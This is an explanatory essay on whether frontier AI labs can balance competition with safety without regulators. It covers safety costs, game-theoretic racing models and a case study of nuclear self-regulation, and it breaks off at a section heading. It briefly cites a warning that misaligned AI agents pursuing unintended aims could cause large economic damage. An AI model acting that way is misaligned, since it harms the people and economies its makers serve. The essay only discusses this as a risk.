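# Can frontier AI companies rely on regulators to reconcile competition with safety, or must they do it themselves?

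## The question: competition, safety and who could set limits

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell access to their models and keep replacing them with stronger ones. Some warn that the technology could do enormous harm. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

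Lowering that risk takes time and money, and a company that spends more of either than its rivals may fall behind them. One remedy is external regulation, meaning rules that a public authority sets and enforces for every company in its jurisdiction. A common objection is that no authority is ready to do this, or will be soon, so the companies have to limit themselves, alone or by agreement.

### What safety costs a frontier company

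Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and monitoring how the model behaves in use. It can also mean not releasing a model, or not starting to train one.

Much of this needs the same computing power that trains models and serves customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) explains that a company with a given amount of computing power can use more of it for safety only by giving customers less service or by taking it from research into more capable models, which then arrive later.

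Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company's own estimate covers a single week and excludes the computing power that serves customers, so taking 6% of the quarterly bill would not show how much it spent on safety. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The two percentages do not show which company does more, since one is a share of research computing and the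 other is the extra computing needed for monitoring.

Safety also takes people away from other work. The data firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the count was too low but did not provide another figure, and xAI did not respond. Later in 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers and researchers from model-building teams to safety and related work and began moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

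Delay is probably the consequence of safety measures that companies fear most, and it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had likely lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes him and also covers a later decision to postpone the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. It objects that outsiders cannot confirm the postponement because they never saw the original start date. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the postponement became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to do little harm.

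### Why a few months' lead matters

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage, and through it revenue, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Falling behind rivals seems to hurt revenue growth too. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read as a slowdown. He attributed it to a period in which Anthropic's models had compared less well with those of its rivals, though he also mentioned seasonal effects. OpenAI came under similar pressure in December 2025. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză*, Google's Gemini model overtook OpenAI on industry benchmarks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant in order to improve ChatGPT.

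Long contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. It has to make the payments even if a delayed model is earning nothing.

Leads are also short. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese developers, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece on the partisan site Freedom Bunker that reproduced parts of his essay. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

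Being first is not always a large advantage, however, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) concede in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if this holds for AI, the pressure to hurry is weaker than the companies believe. They add that an AI race may have no finishing line, in which case the incentive to hurry lasts as long as the gaps between companies stay small.

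### Customers, liability and regulation

Companies in most industries face three pressures to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods or pay less for them. Liability law lets people who are harmed sue the maker. Regulators set minimum standards and punish companies that miss them. Drug companies also benefit from moving fast, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that these pressures make failure expensive for the company responsible.

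All three are weaker for frontier AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and the harm may fall on others. A firm that buys a coding model, for example, has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect a stranger's network.

AI companies can be held liable, and Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. But courts mostly act after the damage, and a company can pay out no more than it and its insurers have, so it would bear much less of the loss from the worst disasters than everyone else would. Amodei has also rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

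Regulators could set safety limits, and an industry may profit from them. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) pointed out that airlines benefit commercially because governments monitor safety closely and investigate every incident. But OpenAI doubted that ordinary regulation would work as well for AI, because the technology changes quickly and developers know far more about it than regulators do.

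### The collective action problem

A collective action problem arises when each party does better by not contributing, yet all would be better off if all contributed. Two companies might each have a model nearly ready and think two more months of testing would be wise. If both wait, both products are safer and neither company gains an advantage, but a company that waits alone loses customers. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both release early. A race to the bottom is this process repeated, with each company lowering its safety effort because its rivals do or might.

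The companies share some risks. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The term "collective action problem" applies only if the companies want more safety than they now provide. A company that would test just as little without rivals does not have this problem, and an agreement with its competitors would not make it more careful. The public also does not always gain when companies solve such a problem among themselves. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers, but buyers benefit from it. Safety differs because people outside the companies bear much of the harm. For the same reason, the level of safety that the companies would choose together could still be lower than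 the level the public would choose.

### Two meanings of an internal solution

People who want the companies to solve this themselves may mean either of two arrangements. Under single-company restraint, one company limits itself, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's postponed training run is an example. Under joint self-regulation, the companies agree on limits that no law requires. Amodei called for this in September 2026, arguing that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

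Restraint by one company does not by itself solve the collective action problem. The company puts itself at a disadvantage unless its example changes how its rivals behave. Anthropic hopes for what it calls a "race to the top", in which recruits, customers or the press reward a good practice and rivals copy it.

An agreement would remove the disadvantage only if everyone kept to it, so someone has to check compliance and penalize breaches. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also violate competition law. Amodei said that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", so joint self-regulation may depend on the state.

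These options can coexist. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a research review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, sorts solutions to collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by a community, and casts doubt on whether any one of them could cover the whole range of AI problems. The companies differ over which should lead. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that the labs would agree among themselves, while Anthropic asked for a law (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

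### Three claims

The case for an internal solution usually starts from three claims, and each can be true or false independently of the others:

1. Competition pushes safety below the level that the companies themselves would choose.
2. A rule that binds all of them would correct this.
3. A regulator able to enforce such a rule may not exist in time.

The claim about competition involves a comparison with a world without rivals, which nobody can observe. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused work on its most capable models at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That fits the claim, but a company that preferred speed would also have a motive to blame its competitors. Companies' behavior under different levels of competitive pressure is therefore better evidence than their statements about it.

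A common rule removes the careful company's disadvantage only if it covers the rivals that matter and somebody enforces it. It also has to require the right things, because a poorly designed rule could discourage useful work or even increase the danger.

Whether companies can rely on regulators depends partly on how soon the danger arrives, and forecasts differ. Amodei's is among the more urgent. He warned in September 2026 that misaligned AI agents, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to 12 months. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Political opposition may be another obstacle. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused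 a slowdown outright that September, and that Chinese state media attacked the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance.

Even if no capable regulator will exist in time, that does not show that companies can reconcile competition with safety themselves. The lack of a regulator gives them no new reason to keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage, and if competition is strong enough to reduce safety, it will also strain voluntary limits. Restraint by one company and agreement among several each need separate evidence that they would work, and every option may fail.

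### Five tests of a capable regulator

A capable regulator is an authority that can change what frontier companies do. Five tests help to judge whether one exists:

- Power: can it stop a training run or a release, or impose a penalty that a very rich company would notice? In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet, although the government had no defined standard for a safe model, as Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, observed.
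- Information: can it find out what happens inside the companies, including before a model goes on sale? Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, opens with the admission that the world cannot see inside AI labs.
- Staff: does it employ people who understand the technology well enough to challenge the companies' experts? An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in fields such as economics, by Hashim's comparison, and a public agency would have to recruit against offers like that.
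- Speed: can it change its rules and reach decisions as fast as the technology moves? A law that singles out models by the computing power used in training may quickly go out of date, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn.
- Reach: does its authority extend to every company whose conduct matters? A US licensing law could stop Anthropic from training a model in California, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from training one in China.

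A regulator's strength on one test does little to make up for weakness on another. An agency that can block a release but employs nobody who can interpret a safety evaluation has to take the company's word for the result. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let a government agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, block or withdraw dangerous models, and would require testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a law would give the agency power and much of the information it needs, but the agency would still have to hire experts and keep pace with the companies, and developers abroad could remain outside its control.

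## What formal models say about competition, safety and rules

Game theory can be used to check the reasoning behind the claims that competition lowers safety and that a common rule would correct this. The modeller specifies the players, the choices open to each, and what each earns from every combination of choices, then works out what self-interested players would do. This shows the conditions under which a company gains by cutting safety and how large a penalty would deter it, but it cannot prove that real companies face those payoffs.

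### Two labs and one decision

Suppose two labs each have a model nearly ready. Each can test it fully, or skip the tests and release early. Payoffs are profits in arbitrary units, minus the harm the lab itself expects to suffer. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real companies.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 20, B gets 70 |
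| **Lab A skips** | A gets 70, B gets 20 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Lab A does not know what Lab B will do, but it earns more by skipping the tests either way. If B tests, A earns 70 by skipping and 40 by testing. If B skips, A earns 35 by skipping and 20 by testing. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both skip is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own decision.

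A promise to test would not help by itself, because it leaves every number in the table as it was.

### Adding a regulator

Suppose a regulator detects skipped testing with probability p and fines the lab F. If its rival tests, a lab gains 30 by skipping, so the expected fine, pF, must be at least 30 to deter it. If the regulator catches one case in five (p = 0.2), the fine must be 150, more than twice what the lab earns by skipping undetected. If it catches half of all cases, a fine of 60 is enough. If the law caps fines at 100, the regulator must catch at least 30% of cases.

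A fine that is too small can leave a lab that tests worse off than a rival that doesn't. With p = 0.2 and a fine of 100, the expected fine is 20. A lab now earns more by testing if its rival skips (20 instead of 15), but it still earns more by skipping if its rival tests (50 instead of 40). The likely result is that one lab tests and earns 20, while the other skips and earns 50.

If the regulator also mistakenly fines labs that tested properly, with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ 30. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the necessary fine rises from 150 to 200. If the regulator cannot tell good testing from bad, p equals q and no fine is large enough.

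### Repeating the game without a regulator

Companies compete repeatedly, since each new model is another round. Suppose there is no regulator, and both labs test until one of them skips testing, after which both skip for good. The lab that skips first gains 30 once, then loses 5 in every later round because it earns 35 instead of 40.

Let w be the weight that a lab gives to the next round compared with the present one. The future losses add up to 5w + 5w² + 5w³ + … = 5w/(1 − w). Cooperation holds if this sum is at least 30, which requires w to be at least 30/35, or about 0.86. The weight reflects impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next round. Even a perfectly patient lab would have to believe, in each round, that the chance of another is at least 86%, which means expecting about seven rounds in total.

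This arrangement depends on each lab seeing what its rival does. If the rival detects a breach only after two rounds, the cheating lab collects 70 twice and the necessary weight rises to 0.93. If detection takes four rounds, the weight rises to 0.96. If the rival never detects the breach, the cheating lab has no punishment to fear and cooperation collapses. Outside evaluators working inside each lab might shorten the delay.

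Cooperation between honest labs can also break down by mistake. Askell and colleagues point out that there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement to develop AI responsibly. They add that some forgiveness is useful, because otherwise a single error or misreading can start a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also weakens the punishment for a real breach.

Cooperation breaks down if both labs know which round is the last. If it is the tenth, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both skip in that round. Good behaviour in the ninth round then protects nothing, so they skip there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Researchers who study such games therefore often hide which round is the last. In the race that people and language models played for *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last.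 With the payoffs in the table, even that chance would be too high to sustain cooperation.

A lab that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do later, much like a player in the last round of a repeated game. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game played once, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

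Companies that cooperate may still agree on something less safe than full testing. In the table, the two labs earn 90 between them when one tests and the other skips, but only 80 when both test. Two labs that trusted each other could therefore take turns skipping and average 45 each instead of 40. This bargain is also easier to keep, since a weight of 0.43 is enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) prove a similar result in a more elaborate model, where under some conditions two firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by both staying at a safe pace.

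### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues work with a general version of the same table and identify five things that make a company more willing to cooperate. With the illustrative payoffs in brackets, they are:

- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot (the 40s).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much (the 20).
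- Low advantage: a company that exploits a careful rival does not gain much (the 70).
- Shared downside: mutual failure to cooperate is bad for both (the 35s).

Market pressure, liability and regulation all work by changing these payoffs. A fine, for instance, lowers both the 70 and the 35s.

Trust alone does not always help. In the example, a lab that puts probability t on its rival testing gains 15 + 15t by skipping, so the more it trusts the rival, the more tempting it is to skip. Trust becomes useful once exploiting a careful rival yields less than cooperating with it. Suppose customers desert a lab that skips testing when its rival does not, cutting its payoff from 70 to 38. Then a lab does best to test if it is more than about 88% sure that the other will. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both labs test and one where both skip, and which one occurs depends on what the labs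 expect of each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Askell and colleagues consider it easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

The shared downside matters most in a repeated game. If labs got 10 instead of 35 when they both skipped safety work, the weight they must place on future payoffs to sustain cooperation would fall from 0.86 to 0.5. A lab that believes an unsafe race would ruin everyone therefore has a stronger reason to keep an agreement. But this depends on each lab's own belief, so if one company thinks the danger is small, its more cautious rivals have reason to doubt that it will keep the agreement.

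### More competitors, and what they know about each other

Real labs choose how much safety to provide, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

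A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

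| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information surprising. When every team knows where it stands, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, which is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that does not know how close its rivals are has no such reason to cut its safety.

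Adding teams or sharing information can sometimes reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

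In a newer model, too, the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of competing labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for research into more capable models. In his baseline, two racing labs each choose 11%, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 53%. With three labs, the share is 50% and the probability 75%; with four, they are 95% and 81%.

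Those figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

### Whether companies can slow down without a regulator

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams decide once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two profit-maximizing firms observe each other and adjust their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at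 full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. They then find three cases:

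1. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot survive. Racing brings enough extra profit to make up for the danger.
2. If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
3. If it is higher still, pacing is stable and a race at all costs is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

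When danger is low, both firms race because they prefer to, so they have no collective action problem. In the middle case they do have one, but it is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because both prefer pacing and neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, if the leader slows down briefly and its rival never does, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing.

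Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. The threat of a permanent race can also keep firms to an agreement, much as it does in the repeated game between the two labs. As long as the hazard stays at or below the upper boundary, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing.

Secrecy can weaken pacing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is below a critical length, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Pacing survives any delay if the danger is high enough, but fails even with full transparency if the danger is low.

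This seems to contradict the finding that information is dangerous, but the effect of information depends on whether companies can respond to what they learn. In a single race, knowing that a rival is close only gives a company a reason to take more risk, whereas companies that can watch each other and retaliate can use the same knowledge to enforce restraint. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if the companies already have some arrangement to enforce.

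Gan is much less hopeful about voluntary limits. In his model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so labs cannot threaten to retaliate. If one lab adopts the slow pace that would suit the industry as a whole, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all labs. In his baseline, if one lab slows down only slightly, the others do not respond. A voluntary pledge by all the labs would also fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

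Whether joint self-regulation can work therefore depends partly on whether companies can detect a breach and react while it still matters. Fudenberg and Koh's model makes this easier by assuming only two firms, both of which know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ability to measure expected harm from real AI systems was extremely limited.

### What a common rule would have to control

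Gan calculates how much a rule for every lab could achieve. In his model, a month of delay reduces danger because safety researchers have longer to learn, but a lab will wait only if that reduction outweighs what it loses by waiting. A lab racing its rivals would accept another month only if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 7.5 come from the risk of losing the commercial prize to a rival, 0.5 from the lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.25 from receiving the profits later. If a common rule slowed all labs equally, only the last of these would remain, and the industry would accept the extra month for a reduction of 0.25 points.

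As a result, three racing labs finish the period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% probability. A rule that could delay the labs by at most a year would lower the probability only to 47%. A perfect liability law might make each lab count all the danger from its own research. In this model, the probability would then be 33%, because the labs would still compete for the prize.

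A rule on safety spending may reduce risk less than it appears to, because labs can respond by speeding up capability research. Gan models a rule that makes every lab raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by increasing their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

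Which companies are regulated can also matter. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests first, the specialist adds to its work, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

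In the simplest version, with equal revenue shares and no rule, each firm contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product ends up at 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 0.4 units. The product already meets that standard, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. By contributing nothing, the developer earns 0.2 from its share of the revenue from safety, more than the 0.1875 it would earn after costs by contributing 0.25. It therefore stops contributing, the specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

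A rule on both firms can instead make the product safer and leave both firms better off. If the developer must contribute at least 0.3 to safety and the finished product must reach 0.6, each firm earns 0.21 from safety after costs, up from 0.1875. The firms could not have achieved this with a promise, because once one had committed itself, the other would have saved money by contributing less. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation in this case as a commitment device.

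One paper models a single general-purpose AI developer and a specialist customer. It proves that whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without a rule, some weak rule on the specialist backfires, while a rule on the developer alone never does. The proof assumes that the regulator enforces its standards strictly. The result supports placing duties on frontier companies as well as on their customers, but with only one developer in the model, it doesn't show how several frontier companies would respond to each other.

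### When a rule does more harm than good

A rule can also be unnecessary. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating the best one. In its model, developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize. Those who ignore safety work s times as fast but lose everything with probability r.

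In a short race, the prize matters much more than the revenue along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. If both are careless, they reach it s times sooner, but each loses its share with probability r. Both therefore do better by being careful when s(1 − r) is less than 1, or equivalently when r is above 1 − 1/s. Careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one.

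If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without a rule. Between the two, they would all be better off with safety but do not choose it, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they earn more on average by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule would reduce welfare. With more than two developers, regulation helps over a wider range, and there is no longer a range where developers choose safety without a rule.

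The conclusion about low risk depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so at this speed they would advise against a safety rule even if carelessness had a 30% chance of ruining the developer. They found the same thresholds when the competitors shared the damage. But a disaster that also hurt people outside the race would justify regulation at a much lower risk.

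In the model, a careless developer that the regulator catches loses its revenue for that round. In a short race, this penalty doesn't change either threshold, even if the developer also loses its revenue in all later rounds, because it can still win the final prize, which is worth far more. To be effective, a penalty has to put that prize at risk, for example by blocking the release.

In long races, ordinary revenue matters more than the distant prize, and monitoring has a much greater effect than in short ones. Han and colleagues also find cases where developers are too careful for their own collective good and the authorities should encourage more risk.

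One way to avoid over-regulation is to penalise only developers who make a voluntary safety commitment and then break it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the research that followed, compares this approach with penalising all unsafe behaviour. Penalising all unsafe behaviour reduces it where that is useful, but also suppresses beneficial innovation where the risk is low. Limiting penalties to developers who made a commitment greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and avoids over-regulation. However, a company that expects to break the commitment has a reason not to make one.

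### Which assumptions matter most

The size of the effects depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The fine of 150 and the weight of 0.86 follow from the payoffs chosen for the example. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. He then sets the strength of the contest for the prize so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research, so the prize's large role is partly a result of that choice. No strength of contest would produce the 50% if the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%.

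Whether there is a dilemma at all depends on other assumptions, such as that arriving first is valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The incentive to race weakens as W approaches zero.

The need for a safety rule also depends on who suffers from a disaster, because a lab that bore enough of the damage from its own carelessness would be careful without one. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which studies punishments and rewards for safety, argues that AI risk falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone collectively. Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a disaster at one lab ruins all of them. Under that assumption, each lab gives too little weight to the danger it creates, but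 rivals also share an interest in avoiding a disaster.

Most of the case for slowing down depends on safety improving in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes, like Fudenberg and Koh, that safety improves at a fixed rate however much the players invest. Gan finds that if researchers learned nothing during the delay, even a common rule would not slow the labs down, because waiting would only expose them to dangerous models for longer. The same could happen if safety researchers needed the next generation of models to make progress.

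Gan shows that the race would disappear if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately and in full. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger that its research added. He does not expect this in practice, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies released.

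## What happened in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance

Nobody has measured the payoffs that the formal models depend on, but other dangerous industries have faced the same choice between self-regulation and government regulation. US nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each set up a joint safety programme after a disaster. US airlines and aircraft makers answer to a federal safety regulator. US stockbrokers answer to an industry body that a federal agency supervises.

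### Nuclear power: private inspections backed by a public regulator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of what followed, draws on more than a hundred interviews. It describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The utilities acted because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, which is what the book's title refers to.

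INPO sends inspection teams to each plant. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO's criteria are broader and stricter than the legal minimum. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and near misses from every plant and warns the other plants about the important ones. But it has no legal authority over the utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). Claims Journal (2010), an insurance trade publication, attributed INPO's influence to the involvement of every operator's top executives and to reviews that are harsh but private.

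However, other bodies can penalize the utilities. Their mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, can close a plant, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study by King and Lenox mainly about chemicals, reports that INPO had by then twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

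The most commonly quoted measure of success is the share of time that reactors ran. According to Claims Journal, it was about 60% a year after the accident, and by 2010 it had been above 90% for three years. This measures reliability, and accident risk only indirectly. INPO may deserve much of the credit for the improvement, but these figures cannot show how much. Every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period.

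Separate evidence suggests that government scrutiny mattered. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares reactors by how long the government spent reviewing their operating licence applications. A 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events per month once the plant was running. This is a correlation, but it held after many statistical controls.

INPO's secrecy drew criticism. The campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's confidential reports with the NRC's public ones and found operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Walsh, who co-chaired a local citizens' group, objected that an industry body had become the watchdog and was ending the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog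 group POGO, quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, however, reported no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had occasionally not issued a warning because INPO had already done so.

INPO also had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most of its members were local monopolies whose prices the government set, so a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one. Regulated utilities later sold about half of US reactors to independent companies whose prices were not regulated, which partly tested whether competition would undo the progress. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and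 nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data used for this kind of research and found a much smaller effect, which disappears if 2008 and 2009 are left out. Neither study found signs that market pressure made the reactors more dangerous. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner profits from avoiding problems that would shut it down. INPO and the NRC also kept inspecting the plants after the sales.

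After the 2010 oil spill, the US government's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Such a body might have shared its evaluations with insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission considered a change in the industry's own safety culture most crucial, but also wanted more effective government oversight. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, stressed that the commission saw self-policing as a supplement to government regulation.

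### Chemicals: a code without penalties

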